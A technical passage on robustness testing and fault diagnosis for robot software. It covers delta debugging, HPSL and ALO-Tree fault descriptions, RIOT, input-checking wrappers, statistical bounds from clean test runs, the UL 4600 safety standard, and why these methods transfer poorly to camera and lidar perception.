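Suppose a planner receives eight messages and crashes because a NaN goal arrives after a map. The tool isn't given this cause, so it has to test smaller sets of the messages. To be certain of finding the smallest set that causes the crash, it might have to test all 255 of them. Zeller settles for a 1-minimal set, which is one where removing any single message makes the failure disappear.

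According to its documentation, *ddmin*, an implementation in R, first divides the messages into two blocks and replays each block alone. If one of them causes the failure, the tool continues with that block. Otherwise, it leaves out one block at a time and continues with the first remainder that still causes the failure. If no remainder does, it doubles the number of blocks. It stores every result so it never runs the same test twice.

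| Test | Messages replayed | Crash? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | No |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | No |
| 3 to 6 | 1 and 2; 3 and 4; 5 and 6; 7 and 8 | No |
| 7 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | No |
| 8 | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Yes |
| 9 | 1, 2, 7, 8 | Yes |
| 10 to 13 | 1; 2; 7; 8 | No |
| 14 | 2, 7, 8 | Yes |
| 15 | 2, 8 | No |
| 16 | 2, 7 | Yes |

The first half of the log has no goal and the second half has no map, so neither crashes the planner. No quarter does either. In test 8, the planner still crashes without messages 3 and 4, so the tool discards them. In test 9, it discards messages 5 and 6 in the same way. The tool then moves on to single messages and is left with the NaN goal and the map, which is a scaffolding message.

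For such a short log, the method takes more tests than necessary. Leaving out one message at a time would take eight tests, plus two to confirm the result. The method saves tests when the log is long. If a single message out of 12,000 causes the failure, leaving out one at a time takes 12,000 replays, while repeated halving takes at most 28.

A 1-minimal result can still contain unnecessary messages. Suppose the log also has a message that locks the planner and a later one that unlocks it. If the tool removes only the unlocking message, the planner ignores the goal, and if it removes only the locking message, the planner rejects the unlocking message and stops. The tool may therefore keep both messages, even though the crash would still occur without them.

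Leaving out messages can also cause a different failure from the one being investigated. For example, a planner that receives a goal but no map may crash because the map is missing. A tool that checks only for a crash would treat this as the original failure, so it should also compare some detail, such as where in the program the crash happened.

When testers can't replay a log, they can apply delta debugging to the robot's surroundings. In *Automated Environment Reduction for Debugging Robotic Systems*, Von Stein and Elbaum ran a simulated Husky, a small ground vehicle, in three scenes where it failed, including a ditch and a pile of rubble. Their tool removed groups of objects and ran the robot again. On average, it removed 78% of the objects while still reproducing the original failure.

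Von Stein and Elbaum point out that delta debugging assumes a program behaves the same way each time. So when a reduced scene did not reproduce the original failure, their tool ran it three more times before accepting that result. This helps, but a failure that occurs in one run out of three would still not appear in any of the four runs about 20% of the time. The tool would then keep objects it could have removed.

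### Lists of triggering values

Delta debugging leaves the developer with a few whole messages, each of which may have many fields. For the second stage, ASTAA uses Hierarchical Product Set Learning (HPSL), which Vernaza, Guttendorf and colleagues (2015) developed in *Learning product set models of fault triggers in high-dimensional software interfaces*. HPSL starts from an input known to cause the failure and chooses which inputs to test next. This helps with rare faults, because a method that learns from random inputs might run for a very long time before it finds its first failure.

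HPSL first finds the relevant fields by repeatedly dividing the message's fields into groups. Suppose a message has 1,000 fields and only one of them matters. The tester gives half of the fields normal values. If the failure disappears, the relevant field is in that half; otherwise, it is in the other half. Repeating this on the half that contains the field finds it within ten queries. With several relevant fields, the search has to follow more than one group, but it still needs few queries as long as few fields are relevant.

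The method then describes the fault by a list of triggering values for each relevant field. For k fields with lists V₁ to Vₖ, the set of inputs that cause the failure is their Cartesian product:

F = V₁ × V₂ × … × Vₖ

An input belongs to F if every relevant field's value is on that field's list. The reverse-gear bug fits this description well. With a speed limit of 3 metres per second, the gear list contains only "reverse" and the speed list might contain −4, −6 and −100, any of which causes a violation in reverse.

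The formula assumes that whether a value belongs on one field's list doesn't depend on the values of the other fields. If this holds, the tester can vary one field of the failing input at a time. For three relevant fields with 15 possible values each, this takes about 45 queries, while testing every combination would take 3,375.

The assumption fails for a fault that Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, in *Active Learning Omnivariate Decision Trees for Fault Diagnosis in Robotic Systems*, use as an example. A program reserves memory for a two-dimensional array and fails if width × height exceeds the memory limit. With a limit of 1,000,000 cells and three possible values for each field, the results are:

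| | Height 100 | Height 1,000 | Height 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 100 | Works | Works | Works |
| Width 1,000 | Works | Works | Fails |
| Width 10,000 | Works | Fails | Fails |

To include all three failures, both lists must contain 1,000 and 10,000. But then the description also includes an array of 1,000 by 1,000, which has exactly 1,000,000 cells and works. Removing 1,000 from the width list excludes that array, but also excludes the failure at 1,000 by 10,000. No pair of lists is correct for all nine combinations. Two pairs together could be, but a developer would have to guess from them that the program multiplies the two numbers.

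Fixed lists of test values are also imprecise. If 64 works and 128 fails, the limit could be anywhere in between. Still, Vernaza and colleagues found their method more reliable than a basic decision tree, and it helped debug a commercial autonomous ground vehicle.

### Decision trees with conditions taken from code

In 2024, the NREC group presented a successor to HPSL called Active Learning Omnivariate Decision Trees, or ALO-Trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction, here "fails" or "works". "Active learning" means the tool chooses each new query based on earlier results, and "omnivariate" means the tree can contain different kinds of question. Hutchison and colleagues kept HPSL's search for the relevant fields and replaced every later step.

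The tool starts with a sample that covers the range of each field evenly. For ten queries, it divides each field's range into ten bins and draws one value from each. The bins have equal width on a roughly logarithmic scale, so small numbers get more queries than they would on a linear scale. The tool reserves one bin per field for NaN, infinity and minus infinity.

Sometimes nearly all of these queries work, which leaves too few failures for a useful tree. The tool then picks new inputs around a known failure, within half the distance to the nearest input that worked. If the new inputs also work, that distance shrinks, so the next inputs are even closer to the failure.

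An ordinary decision tree compares one field with a constant in each question. It can only approximate the rule "width × height > 1,000,000" by a staircase of many small steps. ALO-Trees can ask questions in the forms that programmers use in their code, where x and y are fields and a and c are constants:

```
x is NaN                 x is infinite
x < c                    x = c
x = y                    int(x) = int(y)
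x + a*y < c              x + a*y = c
x * y < c                x * y = c
```

The form "x + a*y < c" also covers the question "x < y", with a = −1 and c = 0. The researchers chose these forms based on the faults they had found in more than 20 autonomy systems. Combinations with "and" and "or" don't need separate forms because asking one question after another produces them.

To find the constants, the tool pairs failing inputs with nearby working ones and treats the midpoint of each pair as a point on the boundary. Suppose an array of 1,000 by 900 works and one of 1,000 by 1,120 fails. The midpoint is 1,000 by 1,010, which suggests a limit of 1,010,000 cells. Another pair might suggest 990,000. The RANSAC algorithm then looks for the constants that fit as many of these points as possible. It can safely ignore the rest because they may belong to another condition, which a later question can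 describe.

The tool treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.5 or 1% of c, whichever is larger. The researchers report that this works reasonably well, but it is too coarse for some fields. For example, the Fetch robot's torso moves between 0 and 0.4 metres, so the test "x = 0.2" would accept every permitted position. Only the inequalities are useful for such a field.

At each step, the tool chooses the question that best separates failures from successes. It measures how mixed a group of queries is by its entropy:

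H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

p is the share of failures in the group. The entropy is 0 if all the queries had the same outcome and 1 if half of them failed. The best question is the one that gives the resulting groups the lowest average entropy, weighted by their size. The tool stops dividing a group when its queries all had the same outcome, it has fewer than five queries, or no question lowers the entropy.

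The tool then prunes the tree in two steps. First, it uses a standard method that looks for the simplest tree whose performance is within one standard deviation of the best. Second, it removes questions that are no longer needed. For example, "x < y" may separate the queries fairly well at first, but the questions below it may turn out to describe the whole fault. The tool then tries replacing "x < y" with one of those lower questions.

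### Choosing the next query

A tree's predictions can be wrong near the boundary between failing and working inputs, and in regions where nobody has run a query. The tree's confidence is unreliable in these unqueried regions because it can be very high far from the boundary, even without any data there. Hutchison and colleagues therefore estimate uncertainty from distances to earlier queries.

Suppose the tree predicts "fails" for a possible input. Let a be the distance to the nearest known failure, and b the distance to the nearest input that worked. The tool computes:

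S = (1 + 1/a) / 2

B = b / (a + b)

P = √(S × B)

S measures support. It falls towards 0.5, the level of chance, as the nearest query with the predicted outcome gets farther away. B measures how clearly the input lies on the predicted side of the boundary. P is the estimated probability that the prediction is right. The tool runs the input whose P has the highest entropy, because its outcome is the hardest to predict.

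| Possible input | a | b | S | B | P | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to a failure, far from any success | 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Between a failure and a success | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Far from all earlier queries | 10 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

In this example, the tool would explore the distant region first and then refine the boundary. The formula is a rule of thumb rather than a true probability. For instance, S exceeds 1 when a is below 1, so a programmer would have to cap it.

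Testers often run several robot simulations in parallel, and the formula alone would pick nearly the same input for all of them. To avoid this, the tool treats each chosen input as if it had already produced the predicted result, which lowers the uncertainty around that input before the next choice. It discards these predicted results once it has chosen the whole batch.

NaN and infinity need separate treatment because there is no meaningful distance between, say, NaN and 5. The tool divides the inputs into domains according to which fields have special values. One domain might contain all inputs whose width is NaN, and within it, the tool measures distances using only the other fields. Each field can be an ordinary number, NaN, infinity or minus infinity, so k fields give 4ᵏ domains. Two fields give 16 domains, and nine give 262,144. The tool can't search all of these, so it favours domains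 where recent queries made the results more varied. The researchers expect this to be enough because, in their experience, most bugs require at most one or two special values.

### The evaluation on imitated bugs

Hutchison and colleagues compared ALO-Trees with HPSL on seven bugs. Three came from an automated cargo vehicle that drives in convoy, three from ArduPilot, and one from demonstration software for the Husky. They wrote a short Python function for each bug rather than running the robots. The function takes the field values and returns whether the failure would occur. For two of the bugs, they could not tell whether a symbol in the code was a variable or a constant, so they wrote several versions, for ten functions in all.

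For ArduPilot, the researchers based the functions on corrections that its developers had made to conditions in the code. An input counted as a failure if the old and corrected conditions gave different answers. They chose three bugs at random from the ten suitable ones they had identified, which is a reasonable safeguard against picking easy ones.

Each method started from one failing input and ran 120 times on each function. The researchers then checked its description of the fault on 1,000 random inputs, at least 10% of which failed and at least 10% of which worked. They scored it by balanced accuracy:

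balanced accuracy = (share of failures recognised + share of successes recognised) / 2

If 100 of the inputs fail and 900 work, the useless description "it never fails" is right for 90% of the inputs, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failures and on successes, is only (0 + 1)/2 = 50%. A description that is right for 80 of the failures and 855 of the successes has a balanced accuracy of (0.80 + 0.95)/2 = 87.5%.

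ALO-Trees did better than HPSL in all but two cases and needed 35% to 50% fewer queries. These percentages exclude the search for the relevant fields, which is the same for both methods. If that search took 40 queries, and the remaining work took 100 with HPSL and 60 with ALO-Trees, the total would fall from 140 to 100, or by 29% instead of 40%.

The descriptions are also easier to read than lists of values. For one ArduPilot bug, the tree checks whether the flight mode is 2, whether the field `acro_roll` is below 4500.00007, and whether `angle_max` is less than `acro_roll`. These checks closely match the code the developers changed. Hutchison and colleagues believe such a tree would lead a developer to the faulty code, though they did not test this with developers.

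Neither method could describe a fault in the cargo vehicle that occurs when two fields are not the sine and cosine of the same angle. A consistent pair satisfies x² + y² = 1, as 0.6 and 0.8 do. The group had seen an inconsistent pair, 0 and 0, in a real configuration file. The consistent pairs form a circle, which none of the available questions can describe. Adding "x² + y² = c" to the list of questions would probably solve this case, but somebody has to think of each new form in advance.

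ALO-Trees also did worse on a fault with nine relevant fields: two floating-point numbers, three integers and four true-or-false values. The fault had several separate triggering conditions, the kind of problem HPSL was designed for. The researchers suspect nine fields are too many for their method, but consider such faults rare because often only one or two fields matter.

Bugs in the group's earlier study commonly depended on the values of 10 to 14 fields, although only a few of those fields had to be altered from their normal values to trigger the bug (low mutation dimensionality). If a tester keeps the other fields at their normal values and lets the tree describe only the altered ones, the description is short but omits conditions that the unaltered fields also had to meet, such as the vehicle being in reverse.

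The Python functions leave out much of what makes diagnosis hard on a robot. They give the same answer every time, whereas a real fault may appear in only four runs out of five. One failing query in five would then be labelled "works", and the tree might add questions to fit the wrong labels. The functions also take a single set of values, so the evaluation doesn't cover faults that depend on the order or timing of messages. The ArduPilot functions consist of comparisons copied from source code, which is the form that ALO-Trees are designed to find. The method looks promising for faults caused by a wrong condition, but a fair test on robots would have to include noisy runs and other kinds of faults.

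### Other approaches to diagnosis

Some recent methods address these gaps, although most were developed for ordinary software. *Active automata learning and testing techniques for obtaining concise bug descriptions* (2025) deals with sequences of actions. It starts from a model of all possible tests and a set of tests known to fail, and uses automata, which are diagrams of states and the actions that connect them. The method suits a fault such as "the wheels start before the wheel module is initialised", which cannot be expressed as a question about field values.

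When each run takes a long time, a tester may have to work with existing results. *BayesFLo* (Ji, Mak and colleagues, 2024; revised 2026) gives an example of a machine-learning program with seven settings, each with two possible values. Four of twelve tests failed, and any of 2,186 combinations of settings could be a cause. Several pairs of settings occurred in three failed tests and no successful ones, and 15 other combinations tied with two failed tests each. Ranking combinations by their number of failed tests doesn't show whether those 15 deserve attention. The BayesFLo method instead calculates the probability that each combination is a cause, and an engineer can include prior knowledge about which are likely. This could save a robotics team many hours of simulation, but the case studies concern the machine-learning program, not a robot.

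*How Execution Features Relate to Failures* (2025) also uses decision trees, but they split on what happened inside the program during a run rather than on the values it received. In preliminary experiments, decision trees did at least as well as the other classifiers tried, including neural networks and large language models. The method requires observing the program's internals as it runs, which a tester with access only to a commercial component's external interfaces could not do.

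*ConceptTree* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that manipulate objects. A decision tree chooses the robot's next skill by checking whether statements about the scene are true, such as "the gripper is holding a can". If the tree chooses the wrong skill, the method compares the tree's path with a nearby path that leads to the right skill, and finds the first statement where the two paths diverge. It then corrects the value of that statement alone and checks which skill the tree now chooses. If the skill is right, the developer knows which statement had the wrong value but still has to find out why.

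## What failures and clean runs show about safety

A developer may respond to a robustness bug report by saying that the bad input would never occur in use. If that is true, the failure is harmless, even if it looked alarming in the simulator.

### Inputs that would never occur

The objection is sometimes right. Suppose the delivery robot's grid planner crashes when the cell size is zero, but the only program that sends it maps always sets the size to 0.5 metres. Nothing in the current robot can trigger the crash, and a team with little time can reasonably fix other bugs first. Extra checks can also do harm. Rushby (2009) warned in a guest lecture that mechanisms for tolerating faults add complexity and often become the leading cause of failures.

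However, the objection holds only if no program, sensor or person supplies an invalid value, now or after later changes. For example, a colleague may move the cell size into a configuration file, and someone may later set it to zero. Hutchison and colleagues report that developers often assume that configuration files are valid and that timestamps never run backwards. They also mention the ExoMars lander, which crashed in 2016 at a cost of $350 million. Its software probably did not allow for timing differences between sensors, and it registered a landing while still several kilometres above Mars.

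The group's other reply is that most of its bugs had low mutation dimensionality, meaning that changing only a few fields in normal traffic triggered them. If changing one field is enough, the triggering input is close to normal operation and therefore likely to occur. This argument is convincing for a speed with the wrong sign, but less convincing for infinity in a field that no sensor or program can set to infinity, because that input is also only one change from normal traffic.

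In one case, ASTAA found that a robot arm's software could set the arm's angle to an unbounded negative value, which would let the arm hit and damage the robot's base. The developers ignored the report because they considered the input implausible. A few weeks later they accidentally triggered the bug on the real robot, and the arm seriously damaged an expensive end effector, the tool at its tip. They then fixed the bug.

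The 2021 study by Zizyte and colleagues describes an assistance robot that ruined its tool. It is probably the same machine, so the two accounts should not count as two accidents. The case shows that developers can misjudge which inputs are plausible, but not how often. Neither paper reports how many reports developers dismissed with no accident afterward.

### From an inner fault to the robot's outer inputs

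Instead of arguing about plausibility, a tester can look for a way to make the bad value occur. Katz, Zizyte and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Inside Out Testing*, presented a method for this, called RIOT. It starts with a fault in a single component, or unit, and works outwards to the inputs that the whole robot receives. It has four steps:

1. **Unit testing.** The tester alters recorded messages and replays them to one component until it fails.
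2. **Generalisation.** The tool reduces the failing log to a few messages, identifies the relevant fields and learns a rule for the values that cause the failure, using the diagnosis methods described earlier.
3. **Permeability analysis.** The tool varies one outer input over many runs and compares the relevant inner fields with those from runs in which that input stayed fixed. A statistical difference means that the outer input affects the inner field.
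4. **Activation.** An optimisation algorithm changes the outer inputs, measures how far the inner values still are from satisfying the rule, and tries to reduce that distance to zero.

The rule from the second step gives the search more values to look for. It may be impossible to produce the exact values in the first failing message from outside, but possible to produce others that satisfy the same rule. The third step narrows the search but cannot replace it, because it shows that two values are connected but not how. If the fourth step succeeds, the tester has a log of outer inputs that reproduces the failure, which is harder to dismiss than a report about an internal message.

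Katz and colleagues demonstrated the method on `move_base`, the navigation program of the Husky ground vehicle. They took a recording of an example run, kept the few thousand messages sent to this program, and altered them until it crashed. Delta debugging reduced the log to a single message, an update to the map. The program crashed when the product of two of the message's fields, x and y, was negative or very large. For instance, x = −5 and y = 3 would crash it, but x = −5 and y = −3 would not.

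Permeability analysis found several outer inputs that affected these fields, including the robot's measured velocity and the coordinates of its goal. The activation step then found that certain goals crashed the program:

```
-100 < goal x < 100   and   -100 < goal y < -80
```

This is a strip along the lower edge of the map. Goals beyond the edge caused no crash because the robot does not drive off the map.

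The goals in the strip are mostly ordinary coordinates, so a dictionary of exceptional values would not contain them. Katz and colleagues estimate that random testing would need about 60,000 tests for a 90% chance of hitting the strip, which implies a chance of about 1 in 26,000 per test. That estimate depends on where the random goals lie. Since the strip covers 200 × 20 = 4,000 square units, the goals would have to come from a square roughly 10,000 units on a side, almost all of it off the map. If the map is 200 by 200 units, random goals on the map would hit the strip one time in ten, and 22 of them would give a 90% chance of a crash. The example is therefore good evidence that RIOT can connect an inner fault to an outer input, but not that simpler tests would have missed the fault.

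It also contains a case where the developers' objection would have been correct, because no outer input can cause the crash on the unmodified robot. In the Husky's original code, `move_base` ignores map updates and relies on complete maps. The researchers modified the code to use the updates so that they could demonstrate the method.

An unsuccessful search would not have proved the robot safe, because the optimisation may miss a combination that causes a failure. Any result holds only for the version of the robot that the tester ran. The last two steps also require the whole robot or a simulation of it.

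### What input checks prevent

Adding a check often takes less work than determining whether an input can occur. Hutchison and colleagues use "wrapper" for code that examines data before a component uses it. Of the 112 ASTAA bugs they assessed for whether wrappers would have prevented them, single-value wrappers would have prevented 58 (52%) and consistency wrappers 40 (36%). Neither type would have prevented the other 14 (12.5%).

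For the delivery robot, one wrapper of each kind might be:

```
if not (0 <= platform height <= 0.4): reject
if width * height != number of map entries: reject
```

Like the corrected speed check, the first line rejects NaN. Single-value wrappers can also catch empty lists, unknown mode numbers and negative values in fields that must be positive. Hutchison and colleagues recommend checking configuration files as well as network messages, and consider the extra computing time small.

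The group judged each bug after finding it, when they already knew which value had caused it. A team that writes its wrappers in advance will forget some checks, as the original programmers did. The 87.5% figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on what such checks would have achieved in these projects.

A robot that rejects a bad value still lacks a correct one. If the delivery robot is moving at 1.2 metres per second and discards two seconds of speed messages, it travels 2.4 metres without a current speed. The programmer has to decide what the robot does until a valid message arrives.

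| Response to a speed of NaN | When it is reasonable | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last good value | A single message is bad | The values stay bad and the robot speeds up unnoticed |
| Replace it with zero | The robot really is standing still | The controller responds to a speed of zero by accelerating |
| Stop the motors | A slow ground robot on a level floor | A drone falls, or a car blocks a busy lane |
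| Switch to a simpler controller | The robot has to keep moving | The simpler controller has a fault that nobody has tested for |

Keeping a vehicle fully operational after a fault is expensive. Koopman and Wagner suggest "safing missions" to reduce that cost. After a fault, a car would abandon its trip and only have to reach a safe place, for example by pulling over. For aircraft, the standards organisation ASTM (2021) describes a related arrangement called run-time assurance, in which a safety monitor watches a complex function while it operates and controls how the aircraft uses the function's output.

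The rejection also needs to be reported to other components. Hutchison and colleagues advise that a component should be able to report errors to the rest of the system and should never fail or restart silently. If the delivery robot's planner restarts without notifying the navigation program, the robot may continue along an old path while the planner has no map.

### What a clean run proves

A single reproducible failure proves that the software has a defect. A run without failures is harder to interpret, even when it is long. Suppose the grid planner fails on a fraction p of all requests. The chance that n independent requests all succeed is:

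(1 − p)ⁿ

If failures are independent, a planner that fails on 0.1% of requests has a 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of passing 3,000 requests in a row. A planner that fails more often has a smaller chance. After 3,000 clean requests, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore 0.1%. For large n, the bound after n clean requests is roughly 3/n.

Koopman and Wagner's slides include the same rule for road tests, which must cover at least about three times the interval between crashes. To support a claim of at most one crash per million hours, a fleet would have to drive about three million hours without a crash.

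With the running times used earlier, a third of a second for a small planner and five minutes for a whole robot, the effort looks like this:

| Clean queries | 95% upper bound | Time for the planner | Time for the whole robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 seconds | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 17 minutes | 10 days |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 12 days | 29 years |

Even a 0.1% upper bound on the failure rate is a weak guarantee for a component that runs often. A planner that computes 1,000 routes a day could fail once a day on average and still be within the bound.

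The calculation also assumes that the queries are independent. If a tester makes 3,000 queries by altering 300 recordings ten times each, the ten versions of one recording may all succeed for the same reason. In the worst case, the 3,000 queries count as only 300, and the bound is 1%. The software must stay the same throughout, and the checks must recognise every failure that counts. If they detect only crashes, a clean run gives a bound on the rate of crashes but not on the rate of speeding.

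Most importantly, the queries must resemble the inputs the robot receives in use, in the same proportions. Queries from a dictionary of exceptional values don't, so the bound doesn't apply. The real failure rate can be far lower or far higher than the rate in the test. If the planner fails only on NaN, and one real request in a million contains NaN, a test with NaN in every tenth request will show a failure rate of 10% when the real one is 0.0001%. Conversely, suppose the planner fails on goals close to the lower edge of the map, which make up 1% of real requests. If none of the dictionary's ordinary values lies there, 3,000 queries can all succeed even though the real failure rate is 1%.

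What a clean dictionary run does show is that the software handled those particular values in the states it was in at the time. Engineers can include such results in a wider calculation. Research published by the NRC, the U.S. nuclear regulator, used fault injection, the deliberate introduction of faults, to estimate a coverage factor for digital control systems. This is the probability c that a system handles a fault correctly once it has occurred. If faults arrive at a rate λ, the rate of mishandled faults is:

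λ × (1 − c)

Suppose the delivery robot receives a bad speed once in 1,000 hours and handles 98% of bad speeds safely. It then mishandles one about every 50,000 hours. The dictionary test can help estimate c, the share of bad speeds handled safely, if its bad values resemble those that real faults produce. But λ, the rate at which bad speeds occur, has to be estimated from experience with the robot or its parts.

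### Limits of the ASTAA results

The ASTAA study counts bugs rather than queries, so it gives no failure rates for the robots in use. It also has no control group, and Hutchison and colleagues make no strong statistical claims. The study shows that the method finds real bugs in robot software, but it cannot show that another method would have found fewer with the same effort.

Outsiders can't repeat the work because the testing tool, ASTAA, is closed-source and the results for individual systems are confidential. A fault in ASTAA could also have produced false bug reports. Hutchison and colleagues consider this unlikely because the systems' developers confirmed reported bugs, which is a better safeguard than the testers' opinion alone.

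Products in daily use may have fewer such bugs than the prototypes in the study, but the paper also reports them in mature libraries and the more mature research systems. Zizyte and colleagues later reported bugs in five proprietary systems at readiness level 6 or higher and in commercially available robots. By 2021, the group had tested more than 25 systems. These bugs are therefore unlikely to disappear after the prototype stage, though nobody has measured how quickly they become rarer.

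### Robot bugs that simulation can reproduce

Many of the tests described so far ran in simulation, where some kinds of bugs cannot appear. *Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (Timperley, Afzal and colleagues, 2018) examined how many bugs this affects. The researchers searched the history of the ArduPilot autopilot up to October 2017 and found 228 bugs that its developers had fixed. Two of them independently judged the conditions each bug needed to appear, and a third settled their disagreements.

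| Property of the bug | Number out of 228 |
|---|---|
| Needs physical hardware | 10 |
| Needs events that happen at the same time | 13 |
| Depends on the surroundings, such as wind | 22 |
| Depends on a particular configuration | 81 |
| Appears outside normal operation, such as during start-up or recovery from a failure | 44 |
| Crashes the program, or probably does | 6 |

Because the categories overlap, the first three contain at most 45 distinct bugs, so at least 183 (80%) need no hardware, simultaneous events or special surroundings. Some are very simple. In one, if the copter received the command to arm, which readies its motors, while it was already armed, it could not be armed again later. The sequence "arm, arm, disarm, arm" exposes the bug in a simulator.

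The researchers had expected most bugs to be impractical to reproduce in simulation, so their result is encouraging. But it may partly reflect which bugs developers find, report and fix. The records often don't show whether developers found a bug in flight or in a simulator, and simple bugs are easier to report and fix. Bugs that appear only in strong wind on a particular aircraft may remain undiscovered. The researchers also judged most bugs from the code changes and descriptions, and ran only some of the faulty versions. ArduPilot has a fairly simple control loop, so the percentages may not hold for a robot that plans its own route through a crowd.

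A clean simulation can miss the 81 bugs that depend on configuration. In one of them, a command to release the parachute also started a motor test, but only if the operator had built the software with the parachute feature. Even a million simulated flights without that feature would not reveal the bug.

Crashes made up less than 3% of the ArduPilot bugs, compared with about 69% of the ASTAA bugs that crash and hang checks caught. The ArduPilot sample consists of bugs its developers chose to correct, while the ASTAA sample is limited to bugs the tool's checks could detect. In ArduPilot, 205 bugs changed the vehicle's behaviour and 17 only affected logs or status messages. Not all of the 205 were dangerous, since a copter that fails to arm stays on the ground. Timperley and colleagues conclude that fuzzing is unlikely to detect many bugs of this kind.

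### What UL 4600 requires

Safety standards for autonomous vehicles call for several kinds of evidence. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), better known as UL 4600, covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. The current edition, the third, was released in March 2023. The standard centres on a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment.

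UL 4600 requires fault injection, according to Zizyte and colleagues, who cite the 2020 first edition. Robustness testing covers part of this, because altered messages can imitate some sensor faults, network faults and misbehaving software components. The standard also requires run-time monitoring to check that the vehicle responds correctly to faults and that the assumptions behind the safety case hold. It does not require developers to use fault injection and monitoring together.

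A company could inject NaN into the speed messages and check only that the software keeps running, then monitor the speed limit only in normal driving. It would have used both fault injection and invariant monitoring without learning whether the vehicle obeys its speed limit after receiving NaN. Zizyte and colleagues recommend monitoring the safety invariants during fault injection, which takes little extra work once somebody has written them.

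The second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the requirements for faults and hazards. The third-edition changes that UL (2023) lists mainly concern autonomous trucks and behaviour after an incident, and none involves fault injection or monitoring. The requirements for both therefore probably remain, perhaps in different words.

UL 4600 requires the developer to argue that a combination of analysis, simulation, closed-course tests and safe road tests is sufficient, and to repeat the argument for each software update. It sets no fixed number of test miles. UL's *Intent and key principles* adds that the standard defines no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. Meeting the standard's requirements is, in its words, "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. A clean robustness test can support one part of the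 argument, such as the claim that the planner rejects invalid maps, but no number of clean queries alone satisfies the standard.

Developers can also gather evidence after a vehicle goes into service. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* recommends combining UL 4600 with ISO 5083, an automated driving standard that emphasises monitoring vehicles in use. Developers could use records from these vehicles to measure how often bad values arrive, which would supply the missing λ and settle some disputes about which inputs are plausible.

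Outsiders may never see that evidence. The unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that the developer does not have to publish any technical details of the safety case. The assessor must be independent but may work for the developer's company, and the assessment report states how far the product meets the requirements.

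## Why the method does not transfer directly to camera and lidar inputs

A perception system turns data from cameras, lidars and other sensors into statements about the surroundings, such as "there is a person three metres ahead". Much of it is ordinary software that unpacks images, reserves memory and passes on results, and testers can treat this part like any other component. The statements themselves are harder to test because when one is wrong, usually nothing crashes and no value exceeds a limit, so the system passes the robustness test.

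### Faults that the old tests still find

Suppose the delivery robot gets a camera and a person detector, a neural network that has learned from labelled pictures to draw a box around each person. In ROS, a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels arrives in a message with fields like these:

```
height   = 480
width    = 640
encoding = rgb8      (one byte each for red, green and blue)
step     = 1920      (bytes per row)
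data     = 921,600 bytes
```

Apart from `data`, these fields resemble those of any other message, and the tester can alter them in the usual way.

| Change | Acceptable response | A likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Width is 6,400 | Error about the mismatch | Program reads memory beyond the end of the data |
| Width and height are zero | Error | Division by zero when the program rescales the image |
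| Compressed image breaks off in the middle | Error | Decoder crashes or hangs |
| No image arrives for two seconds | Warning that the camera has failed | Detector keeps publishing its last boxes |

ASTAA found faults that testers could recognise without knowing what was in front of the camera. Hutchison and colleagues tested perception modules as well as planning and control modules. Koopman and Wagner list crashes caused by arrays that were too small for an image or a point cloud, which is the set of points a lidar measures. Other programs ran out of memory on very large arrays. Lists of perceived objects also had faults, because two parts of a program could insert or remove items at the same time.

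The dictionary of exceptional values also works on lidar data, since distances are floating-point numbers, which can be NaN or infinite. *Stress Testing Autonomous Systems*, a project page from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, lists out-of-range sensor data among the inputs ASTAA sends.

The encoding field is a borderline case. If the tester changes it from `rgb8` to `bgr8`, the sizes still agree, but the software swaps red and blue. The detector still runs normally but may find fewer people, a failure that crash checks don't reveal.

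### The same test on a planner and on an image

Here is one pass through the generate-and-check loop of a robustness test, for the grid planner and for the detector.

| Step | Planner request | Street image |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Take a normal input | Recorded request with a goal | Recorded picture of a street |
| 2. Choose a value to change | The goal's x-coordinate | The red value of a pixel in the middle |
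| 3. Insert another value | NaN | 255 instead of 131 |
| 4. Run the software | "No path found" | An empty list of people |
| 5. Check for crashes and hangs | None | None |
| 6. Check the answer | Wrong, because an invalid request must produce an error | **The loop stops working here** |
| 7. Find the cause | "Goal x is NaN" | No known failure to explain |

An empty list from the detector is correct if the street is empty and a dangerous mistake if somebody is crossing it. The output alone doesn't show which is the case. A tester could look at the picture and count the people, but not for thousands of queries.

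Step 3 didn't achieve much either, because every whole number a colour byte can hold, from 0 to 255, is valid. The largest value often causes trouble in an integer field, but in the red channel of an image it just produces a bright red.

### How much the number of pixels matters

The image has 640 × 480 × 3 = 921,600 values, and each could be changed to 255 others. That gives 921,600 × 255, or about 235 million, images that differ from the original in a single value. A detector that processes 30 images a second would need 91 days to process them all. Changing two values at once gives about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ images, which would take 29 million years to process.

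Using 91 computers would cut the 91 days to one, but the results would be of little use. One bad value in a message often triggered an ASTAA bug, but changing one value in an image only alters the shade of one pixel. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall occupies up to 4,000 pixels, or 12,000 values. To remove the pedestrian, a tester would have to replace nearly all of those values together with ones that show a plausible piece of street.

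Some neural networks fail after tiny input changes designed to mislead them. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020), a paper on generating test images, doubts that such failures help developers much, because it is unclear how to fix them and the same change is unlikely to occur in practice. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) also considers these changes more relevant to security than to functional testing, but adds that a malfunctioning camera could produce something like them.

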